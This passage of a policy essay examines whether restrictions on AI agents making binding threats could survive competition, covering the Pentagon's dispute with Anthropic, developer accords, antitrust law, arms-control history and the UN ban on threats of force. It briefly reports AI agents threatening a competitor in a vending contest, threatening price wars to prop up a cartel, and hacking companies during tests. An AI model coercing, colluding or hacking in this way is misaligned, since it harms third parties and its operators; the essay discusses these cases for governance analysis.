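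The department's switch from Anthropic to OpenAI could mean either that a limit spread to a second developer or that a developer with stricter limits lost out to one with looser limits. If OpenAI's safeguards work, the department replaced one restricted supplier with another whose restrictions are easier to check. If they don't, OpenAI won the business by accepting terms that Anthropic would not. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because they can't see what the safeguards catch.

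The case suggests that customers may object less to a limit built into a product than to one written into a contract. Hegseth's stated complaint was that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. So a developer that wants to sell restricted agents to governments might do better to leave out any tool that can lock in a payment than to ask for a promise not to use one, though the courts have since made that approach riskier.

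### Two rulings on the same refusal

Anthropic sued under two laws. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, so her ruling left it free to stop doing business with Anthropic but blocked the punishment that went beyond that. This is close to the distinction between a disagreement point and a threat.

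On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority decided that the act does not require hostile intent, and that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term, which was unrelated to its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The third judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

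Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Unless the court rehears the case, the department can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under one law, although Lin's injunction still blocks the other designation.

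The appeals court's reasoning bears on restrictions that a developer trains into a model. Mondaq reports that the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company can't access the model after delivery. Steptoe adds that the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. An agent that can't make binding threats would also refuse some requests a defence ministry might make. A government that wanted AI to threaten its adversaries could probably exclude such an agent, and any contractor's product built on it, on similar grounds.

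In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether this reasoning would also make a cloud provider a supply chain risk for saying it will cut off a customer that doesn't pay its bills.

MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June 2026, but other parts of the government kept dealing with the company. Lin's order describes White House talks in April about Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time, and cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. DW reports that Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for confidential military work before the dispute. A company whose product rivals can't match can keep a limit that would ruin an ordinary supplier, so this dispute probably understates the pressure on a mid-ranked developer.

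### Limits that held or spread

In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) describes. He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for anyone else, and within days Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

Embedding evaluators probably spread because it removes nothing that customers pay for, so a developer that lets evaluators in loses no business to one that doesn't. A restriction on threats removes a feature that some customers would want. Still, embedded evaluators could make such a restriction easier to keep, depending on what the companies let them see and publish.

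Developers have also held products back. Anthropic first offered Mythos outside the company only for defensive cybersecurity work. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now check the identity of customers who want their most advanced cyber capabilities, and both can revoke access. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training in late July after finding that its agents had hacked companies during tests. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over concerns from internal safety tests.

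These examples show that competition doesn't always push a developer to release whatever it has. But they involve dangers that could also hurt the developer, which could face lawsuits or scandals if its model hacked a hospital, for example, whereas an agent's threats mostly harm its owner's rivals. Some interruptions were also involuntary. Biometric Update reports that a government directive in June required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

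Anthropic gained some commercial benefit from refusing the Pentagon's terms. The Decoder reports that its app rose to number one in the App Store, ahead of OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI faced a backlash, and Altman admitted that the "optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor.

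An App Store ranking reflects a burst of downloads and is weak evidence of whether those users stayed or paid. The people who downloaded the app also had a stake in the outcome, because a ban on mass surveillance of Americans protects American phone users. A ban on threats mainly protects the companies that a buyer's agent negotiates with, so the buyer has a reason to support a law but little reason to buy the restricted agent.

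Several large developers publish rules against some forms of coercion. OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers to use its products for threats and intimidation, Google's forbid harassment and intimidation, and Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid threatening or bullying people. These rules are meant to prevent the abuse of individuals and would not clearly cover an AI purchasing agent that locks in a payment to spoil a competitor's launch. Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closer because it covers the model's own behavior. Under it, Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. But bargaining threats target what people do rather than what they believe. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview threatened a competitor that depended on it in Andon Labs' vending contest anyway.

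### The White House accord and laws on developers

The obvious remedy for developers who fear being undercut is to accept a limit together. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

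The accord's most useful feature is that most of the leading American developers signed it at the same time. They could in principle add a rule against binding threats, and the auditor could check compliance. However, no Chinese developer signed, the accord can't constrain anyone who retrains an open model, and a signatory that ignores it risks only embarrassment. An accord with no penalty encourages the same empty promises that appeared in Han and colleagues' model.

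Biometric Update contrasts the voluntary federal process in the United States with binding duties in California and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that makes a major change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore still drop a limit, but it must disclose the change. In the repeated game, this shortens the delay before rivals discover a breach. A rule against threats could therefore work better in such a framework than in an ordinary published policy.

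The law covers catastrophes, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A threat over next year's chips would fall far below that threshold. A threat to shut down a power grid might qualify, so the law is better suited to the worst threats than to common ones.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban probably doesn't cover open threats, because a threat works only if the target understands it. It is more likely to cover a hint disguised as a friendly warning. The act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine those that don't.

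These duties apply to any developer that sells its models in the EU, wherever it is based, so a developer couldn't escape a European rule on threats by moving abroad.

### Whether antitrust law lets rivals agree

Developers that want to act together before any law requires it face another obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to limit their products may be illegal. Felstead examines this problem for a joint pause in AI development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the reason for them. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output, and a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output.

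Safety may not be a valid defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineering work dangerous. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. But a company would have to spend years in court to find out. If it lost, it could owe three times the damages. State attorneys general could also sue even if the federal government chose not to.

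The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. Felstead considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test and others then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The features that make a pact work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

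This is a problem for the repeated-game argument, because mutual restraint between developers requires quick detection and a credible penalty, and a cautious antitrust lawyer would advise against both. Each developer could adopt a restriction on its own and monitor the others' public statements, but that would be the same kind of informal pledge that Google and Anthropic abandoned.

A joint ban on threats is in some respects easier to defend legally than a pause. Developers would still release models and compete on price and quality, but their agents would lack one ability. Developers could also argue that this ability harms competition, as when Claude Opus 4.8 used threats of price wars to prop up a cartel. But a court could see the ban as an agreement among rivals not to offer something that some customers want. Courts have little reason to treat an ability to extort as a valuable feature,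 but "threat" is hard to define, so a badly drafted ban could also cover legitimate hard bargaining. If the ban stopped agents from credibly threatening to take their business elsewhere, it would look much more like a cartel.

A customer can decide on its own to refuse agents without a certificate, but if competing companies agree to refuse them together, they are organising a boycott and could face a similar lawsuit.

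Felstead notes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and that several submissions asked them to protect joint safety work. New guidance would help, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. He thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require the limit, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In June 2026, he saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

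## What arms control agreements show

Congress could require American developers to ship restricted agents, but it could not bind developers in China, and no legislature or police force has authority over both countries. As *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out, states that limit their weapons generally rely on reciprocity instead. Each keeps to the limit because it expects the others to abandon theirs if it doesn't. Governments have made such agreements for well over a century, and each had to decide, as a lone adopter does, whether to give up something a rival might keep.

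### Two limits at sea

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, governments licensed private shipowners to capture enemy merchant ships and keep the proceeds. These privateers gave a country with few warships a cheap way to hurt a country with many. In the Paris Declaration of 1856, the main European powers abolished the practice among themselves, and dozens of other states later joined. The United States declined, and its secretary of state, William Marcy, wrote that a country with a small navy would need privateers in a war against a great naval power. He offered to join if the others also stopped their warships from seizing private property at sea, which would have restricted the large navies too, but no agreement followed.

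Breaches would have been easy to see, because a privateer had to carry its government's licence to prove that it wasn't a pirate. The Declaration was a form of conditional restraint, since it bound its members only towards one another, and they kept to it. Prussia came closest to breaking it in 1870, when it planned to hire private ships into a "volunteer navy". France denounced this as privateering under another name, and Prussia never carried out the plan.

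The United States became more willing to give up privateering when it had the stronger navy. When the Civil War began in 1861, the Confederacy had almost no navy, so it licensed privateers. Lincoln's government, which now had the larger fleet, offered to join the Declaration, but Britain and France refused to let its joining affect the war already under way. Lincoln's government then threatened to hang captured privateers as pirates. The Confederacy drew lots among its Union prisoners to choose officers who would hang in return, and Washington backed down. In 1898, when it had a modern navy, the United States promised not to use privateers in its war with Spain.

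The bargaining argument suggested that the strongest developers and states would be most tempted to drop a restriction on threats. Privateering suggests that who is most tempted depends on the cost of the weapon. If an AI agent with a locked payment or a cyber tool lets a small state hurt a large one cheaply, small states may be the ones that refuse to join.

The rules on submarines had much wider support but failed much faster. In 1930 and again in 1936, the naval powers agreed that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before getting its passengers and crew to safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Germany joined in 1936, and by 1939 nearly 50 states had accepted the rule, including every major naval power. Nobody could hide a breach for long, because ships went missing and survivors described the attacks.

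A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* on the day Britain entered the war in 1939. The submarine's captain had acted against orders, but over the following months the German navy loosened those orders until its submarines could sink almost any ship near Britain without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

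Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, find that rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances tend to fail in war, whereas outright bans do better. They conclude that states at first limited their submarine attacks on ships, but could not keep this up once it became clear that a submarine surfacing to search a ship gives up its main protection and has no room for the ship's crew. A rule that let AI agents punish broken promises but not extort would be of the kind that tends to fail.

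### Gas and germs

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war but let states make and store them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. The protocol had no inspectors, so states would learn of a breach from the casualties.

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Neither victim could retaliate in kind. The major powers entered the Second World War with large stocks of gas and did not use them on each other's armies. As Scharre and Lamberth note, Germany killed with gas on a huge scale in that war, but never against a power that could retaliate in kind. In this case, only states that had kept the means to retaliate were safe from gas, which is a bad sign for an agent that can neither threaten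 nor retaliate.

Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear of retaliation can't by itself explain why chemical weapons went unused, and that a sense of what is acceptable also mattered. The war in the Pacific supports their argument. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and by 1945 Japan could have done little to retaliate if American forces had used gas against its troops on the islands, yet they did not.

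The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession of chemical weapons as well as their use. Inspectors visit military sites and civilian chemical plants. Nearly every state has joined, but Israel has signed without ratifying, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and its government went on using chlorine and sarin. The other members did not suspend its voting rights until 2021. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, and in 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian soldiers. Russia denies both accusations. No state has left the convention in response.

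In the repeated game, one breach ends restraint for everyone, but here almost everyone else kept complying. The most likely reason is that most armies have little use for gas, so they lose nothing by holding back while someone else cheats. If threats by AI agents also turn out to be of little use, a restriction on them might survive cheating too.

The closest arms control example of a state adopting a restriction alone is President Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons in 1969, which he made without waiting for other countries. A treaty followed in 1972, but it did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only when scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

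For about 20 years, the United States kept a restriction that its main rival was breaking, and it was not visibly exploited. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet Union couldn't make demands using weapons it denied having. A secret ability to make AI threats would be just as useless for making demands until its owner revealed it. The case is less reassuring about war, because the Soviet Union could have used the weapons without making any threat first.

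### Leaving in the open

The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines bans their use, production, storage and transfer. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. Members report on destroying their stocks, but there are no routine inspections, so outsiders learn of breaches mainly from mine clearers and people injured by mines.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, announced that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They cited the threat from Russia, which has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in. The treaty delays withdrawal by a state at war until the fighting ends, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, a step the treaty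 doesn't provide for.

These countries joined the landmine ban knowing that Russia was outside it, and they accepted the disadvantage for as long as they thought an invasion unlikely. The bargaining models predict something similar, since a lone adopter's losses grow with the size of the threat it faces. In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth listed the ban among the agreements that had largely succeeded, but three years later five members were leaving it. Keeping a restriction on AI threats through years of ordinary disputes therefore does not show that a developer or state would keep it in a serious one.

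The Ottawa Treaty's withdrawal rules are still worth copying. Members must give six months' notice, so rivals learn of a withdrawal before it takes effect. Withdrawal is also delayed in wartime, which is meant to stop states from leaving when they are most tempted, though Ukraine's case shows how little that clause can restrain a government fighting for its survival.

New START covered only the United States and Russia. It limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads, allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, and required regular exchanges of data. Both sides halted inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after invading Ukraine, and by then the two sides had abandoned three other arms control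 agreements from the same era. In 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on other countries' breaches and goes on honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, gives this some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it didn't leave until 2019. In the repeated game, taking five years to react to a breach makes a victim as easy to exploit as taking five years to notice it. But if the United States waited because the Russian missile made little difference, waiting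 may have harmed it less than the institute implies.

### Inspection and exposure

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that arms control agreements are rare partly because inspections can reveal too much. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain the rarity, in its view, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. But a visit to check a base for banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. An agreement needs enough inspection to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If no amount of inspection meets both conditions, the states don't reach an agreement.

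How much inspection a limit needs depends on how fast a state could break it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state watches another that is tempted to build a weapon in secret. Suppose the second state is better off by 10 with the deal than without it, and would be better off by 30 with the finished weapon. Each round of secret work costs it 1. If the work has a 5% chance of succeeding in any round, trying it for a round while nobody is watching is worth

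−1 + 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 10 = 10

This is no better than keeping the deal, so the state has no reason to cheat even without monitoring. If the chance of success is 20%, cheating for a round is worth 13. To deter cheating, the watching state then needs at least a three in eight chance of catching the work in any round where the work hasn't yet succeeded.

Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, and the great powers limited them between the world wars without any inspections. Bombers could be built faster, because factories that made airliners could soon switch to making them. Inspectors could have checked for this, but Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how weak its defences were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard".

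After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, but it was also trying to get him overthrown. The Iraqi office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Full inspection would have helped his enemies find him, so he obstructed it, although he had suspended the programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

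During negotiations for the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would see its stealth technology. The final treaty instead included continuous monitoring at a missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The equivalent for AI would be a test that showed whether an agent could lock in a threat and revealed nothing else about it.

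This account fits some of the cases well. The Paris Declaration needed no inspectors because privateers were easy to see. New START's inspections worked for about a decade, then became intolerable to Russia. The missiles and procedures had changed little, but the information had become more useful to an enemy. Putin said in 2023 that it was absurd to let Americans inspect Russian bases after Ukraine, with Western help, had struck airfields used by Russia's strategic bombers.

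Coe and Vaynman's theory explains the other failures less well. Everybody could see that navies were breaking the submarine rules, and the five states that left the landmine treaty did so publicly. The theory is about whether states that want a limit can trust each other to keep it, so it explains little once a state stops wanting the limit. Vaynman's 2026 book, as described in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can also make agreements between adversaries possible. The INF Treaty came soon after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. If she is right, the best moment to propose a limit on AI threats may depend more on politics in Washington and Beijing than on progress in inspection technology.

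### What the armed forces want

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, compares the limits on submarine attacks, bombing civilians and gas in the Second World War. He finds that the strength of an international rule predicted poorly whether states kept it, and that each military's culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight and win, was a better predictor. The German navy was too small to beat Britain's in battle and believed it could win by sinking merchant ships. The British navy saw submarines mainly as an aid to its battle fleet and kept to the rules for longer. Most armies disliked gas because it was hard to control and didn't suit their plans, so few generals pressed to use it.

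This explains why a detailed rule with almost universal support failed at sea while a looser one without inspectors held on land, which Coe and Vaynman can't. The American navy fits less well. Before 1941 it had trained its submarines mostly to attack warships, but it still dropped the rule on its first day at war. Japan's distance and dependence on shipping seem to have mattered more than habit.

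Legro's account also helps explain withdrawals from the landmine ban. The Finnish army had long planned to mine its border, and Finland was one of the last countries in the European Union to accept the ban and among the first to leave. But the Baltic states had joined with less reluctance and left at the same time, which suggests Russia's invasion of Ukraine mattered more than military tradition.

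Applied to AI, his argument shifts attention from the rule to the people who would have to follow it. A purchasing department that relies on long-term suppliers might have no need for an agent that makes threats. Defence ministries, however, see coercing adversaries as part of their job, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how strongly one can resent a supplier's limits. Even a well-drafted treaty would be weak if the officials bound by it thought it was foolish.

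### Criteria for AI

Scharre and Lamberth derive two sets of criteria from the history of arms control. How much states want a limit depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its horror, including its effects on civilians and on stability. Whether they can keep it depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether rivals can see breaches, and how many states have to take part. They consider fear of retaliation in kind very important, but think legal form hardly matters, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings.

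A weapon's military value matters most to whether restrictions on it last. The Pope banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but within decades they were common in European armies because they were effective. The value of binding AI threats is much more doubtful. In the survey of British MPs, automating a nuclear threat added only modestly to its force, and in Payne's simulated crises nuclear threats usually failed. Leaders who gave up automated threats could still make threats themselves, so their state would lose only an addition to its power, much as the United States did when it gave up germ weapons.

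Scharre and Lamberth observe that states find it easier to give up a weapon they don't yet depend on, but are reluctant to renounce one whose value they can't estimate. They also warn that exaggerated beliefs about AI could hinder agreement. If one country prevailed in a crisis after making an automated threat, others would probably want the same ability, whether or not automation had affected the outcome.

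A machine that will launch nuclear weapons and that nobody can call off is frightening enough to attract a ban, but an agent that will spoil a product launch is not. A treaty among states is therefore unlikely to begin with agents like that.

A ban on AI threats would also be hard to define clearly. Scharre and Lamberth think "no AI" lacks the clear meaning of "no gas," a rule any soldier can follow. "No AI threats" is not much clearer, because threats are hard to tell from warnings. A narrower rule, such as a ban on giving any AI system irrevocable power to launch a weapon, would be easier to state. Scharre and Lamberth also find that advance bans on new weapons work better when they concern what the weapon is for. The ban on blinding lasers, for instance, covers lasers designed to blind people permanently but not those that dazzle them temporarily.

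The most familiar difficulty is that a restricted agent and an unrestricted one can look the same from outside. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that anything small, quick to produce and similar to civilian goods will be hard to limit, and they give the example that cyber weapons are harder to limit than warships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related dilemma, which is that states want to curb a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. Locked payments raise this dilemma because honest traders also use them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that governments are probably less willing to accept costly checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, though this may change if the dangers come to seem more pressing.

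Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways around this problem. States could admit inspectors, limit physical features such as the size of a drone, regulate behaviour that others can observe, or control the supply of chips. Limits on size or chips would do little to restrict AI threat-making, because an agent can make threats without a special body or much computing power.

Inspection gives less lasting assurance for software than for missiles, because a country needs years to rebuild scrapped missiles but can update its software as soon as the inspectors leave. Suppose the state in the worked example had a 50% chance of restoring the banned ability in a single round. Even if the other side was certain to catch every failed attempt, cheating would be worth −1 + 0.5 × 30 = 14, against 10 for keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman avoid this result by assuming that a round is too short for a state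 to make much progress. For software, that would require continuous monitoring. Scharre and Lamberth suggest either this or building the limit into hardware as possible future remedies.

Regulating behaviour looks more promising than regulating ability, because a binding threat has to be visible to its target. States could copy the 1925 Geneva Protocol by banning binding threats but not the ability to make them, with each state free to respond if another breaks the rule. This would demand less of governments than deploying agents that can't make such threats, and it would need no inspectors. But like the protocol, it would mainly protect states that can retaliate, so a small country without a powerful ally would gain little.

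The number of states an agreement needs depends on the threat it covers. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so those nine could agree to keep AI out of launch decisions. Almost any country could host a company selling AI agents that make threats, so an agreement on those agents would need many more states, and as with the landmine treaty, the ones that matter most might stay out.

### Where the talks stand

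The agreement closest to a limit on AI threats is a November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If the two governments follow it, neither will build a system that launches automatically when an adversary crosses a line. But the statement isn't a treaty, doesn't provide for inspections and doesn't mention threats.

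In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). An incident channel could help if an agent made a threat that its government had not authorised, because the government could disown the threat before the other side responded. Neither arrangement, as announced, limits what a government may tell its agents to do.

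Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on in Geneva for more than a decade under the convention on conventional weapons, which also bans blinding lasers. Under its current mandate, the expert group was to draw up elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one military power can hold up an agreement. The talks cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so they exclude an AI agent's threat of an attack that a human would carry out, as well as any threat to a company's business.

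In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military uses, which would include commercial agents. Their mandate covers matters such as safety, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries, but does not single out coercion by AI agents.

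In a 2025 essay for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva warn that large numbers of interacting AI agents could start to collude and engage in "deceptive, manipulative and coercive behaviour". They describe two states' cyber agents, one built to attack and one to defend, each learning that aggression is rewarded, until their exchange does real-world damage. They want neutral environments for testing how agents from different companies interact, and a "social contract" of norms for how agents treat each other. They also ask governments to add the subject to existing talks. A rule against binding threats could be one of those norms, and companies could use such an environment to test whether their agents follow it, without waiting for a treaty.

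## Laws that forbid states to threaten

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, in force since 1945, obliges every member to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. Because this rule covers threats themselves, while arms control limits what a state may own or fire, its record is probably the best guide to how a ban on AI threats between states would fare. That record is poor, although no state has ever denied that the rule is binding.

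### What Article 2(4) covers

Before 1945, threatening war was an ordinary tool of policy. In 1854, for example, Commodore Perry used an American naval squadron to get Japan to sign a treaty granting trade concessions. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, tried to restrict "war", but governments got round this by not calling their military operations wars. Stürchler explains in *The Threat of Force in International Law* (2007) that the American officials who drafted Article 2(4) of the UN Charter chose the words "threat" and "force" to close this loophole.

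The laws that forbid states to threaten do not define "threat". Kleczkowska (2023) argues in *Threats of Force and International Law* that a threat can be illegal even without a demand. Most lawyers agree that only threats of armed force count, which leaves out economic pressure. The UN's International Law Commission spent years trying to define a crime of threatening aggression for a code of international crimes, then dropped it in 1995 because the idea was too vague.

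Hinted threats are the hardest case, as they are for AI agents. In December 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine, denied that it planned to invade, and told the UN that where it put its forces on its own territory was its own affair. It invaded two months later. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, was not satisfied that American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua amounted to an illegal threat.

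The International Court of Justice gave its clearest rule ten years later, in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), after the UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court said that a threat to use force is illegal if using that force would be illegal in the same circumstances. A state may therefore threaten to defend itself against an attack, but it may not threaten to invade a neighbour that refuses to hand over a province.

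The judges then applied this to nuclear weapons and found that using them would generally be illegal. But after a seven-to-seven split, the president's casting vote left undecided whether it would be illegal when a state's survival was at stake. The judges also declined to rule on the policy of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear-armed states could therefore go on making the threats that mattered most to them.

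An AI rule could borrow the court's test, which works well in some cases. Shutting down another country's power grid in peacetime would normally be illegal, so under the test an AI agent's threat to do it would be illegal too. But the test doesn't cover threats to do something lawful. In the chip dispute, the first company threatens to buy advertisements and freight capacity, and a government could put similar pressure on a rival through purchases that no law forbids.

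### How states have treated the ban

Stürchler studied how states behaved from 1945 to the early 2000s, using two databases of international conflicts and crises. He sorted the cases into open threats made to win concessions, shows of force such as naval manoeuvres, and counter-threats. He lists about 20 crises in which other states refrained from condemning a threat, including China's 1965 ultimatum to India, on which the UN Security Council stayed silent. Governments often cared more about ending a crisis than about ruling on it, and often found it hard to say which side was the aggressor.

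Kleczkowska chose her cases differently, counting something as a threat of force only if a state had called it one. By that standard, states have complained about threats fairly often since 1945, but with little effect. The Security Council can investigate a threat, condemn it, impose sanctions or authorise military action. She finds that it has never formally imposed sanctions in response to a threat of force, and that only a few of the more than 2,600 resolutions it had passed by the time her book came out condemn threats without also condemning the use of force. She cites two about threats by the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, one from 1973 concerning Zambia and one from 1977 concerning Botswana.

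Both methods probably miss the threats that worked best, because a threat that the target quietly obeys may never become a crisis, and a government that gave in has little reason to complain. But neither method can count the threats that governments considered and dropped because of the law, so the ban may do more good than the record of breaches implies.

Some governments don't treat the ban on threats of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter as relevant. In 2017 the United States and North Korea exchanged threats for months, including President Trump's promise of "fire and fury", and neither accused the other of breaking it.

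The ban on threats is weaker than the ban on force for several reasons. The most obvious is that a threat does no visible damage until someone carries it out. Stürchler also blames the Cold War. After concessions at Munich in 1938 failed to stop Hitler, American leaders thought they had to meet aggression with threats of their own, and nuclear weapons then made each side's safety depend on threatening the other. In addition, because nobody worked out which threats were illegal, governments had no clear basis for condemning any, and their silence made the rule even less clear.

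Governments also think that threats can do good. Kleczkowska observes that broad coalitions of states with little else in common have endorsed threats, whereas few states support the use of force. In 1999 NATO threatened to bomb Yugoslavia unless it signed the Rambouillet accords, which would have given its province of Kosovo substantial autonomy. Yugoslavia refused, and NATO bombed it for eleven weeks. The day after the bombing ended, the Security Council passed a resolution that drew on the accords and didn't mention the threats. The Council was also silent about American and British threats against Iraq in 2002, when it was demanding that Iraq disarm. Kleczkowska thinks the Council failed in its duty in both cases.

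Her criticism seems legally fair, but the Council's dilemma is real. If a threat might stop a massacre, many governments will want someone to be free to make it. A ban on AI threats would face less of this resistance if human leaders could still make such threats, since the argument for humanitarian threats doesn't require a machine that nobody can call off.

### Cancelling what a threat wins

The law can also deny a state what it gains by making threats. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an illegal threat or use of force. A state that threatens its neighbour into signing away a province therefore gains no legal right to it.

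As with the 1996 opinion, the test is whether the threat was legal. A peace treaty that a defeated aggressor signs under pressure can be valid because the victor was defending itself. Yugoslavia argued that the Rambouillet accords would have been void if it had signed them. In 1972 Iceland hinted at a similar objection to its 1961 fishing agreement with Britain, which it had made after the British navy had been protecting trawlers in disputed waters. The following year the International Court of Justice accepted the principle but said it could not act on a vague accusation without evidence.

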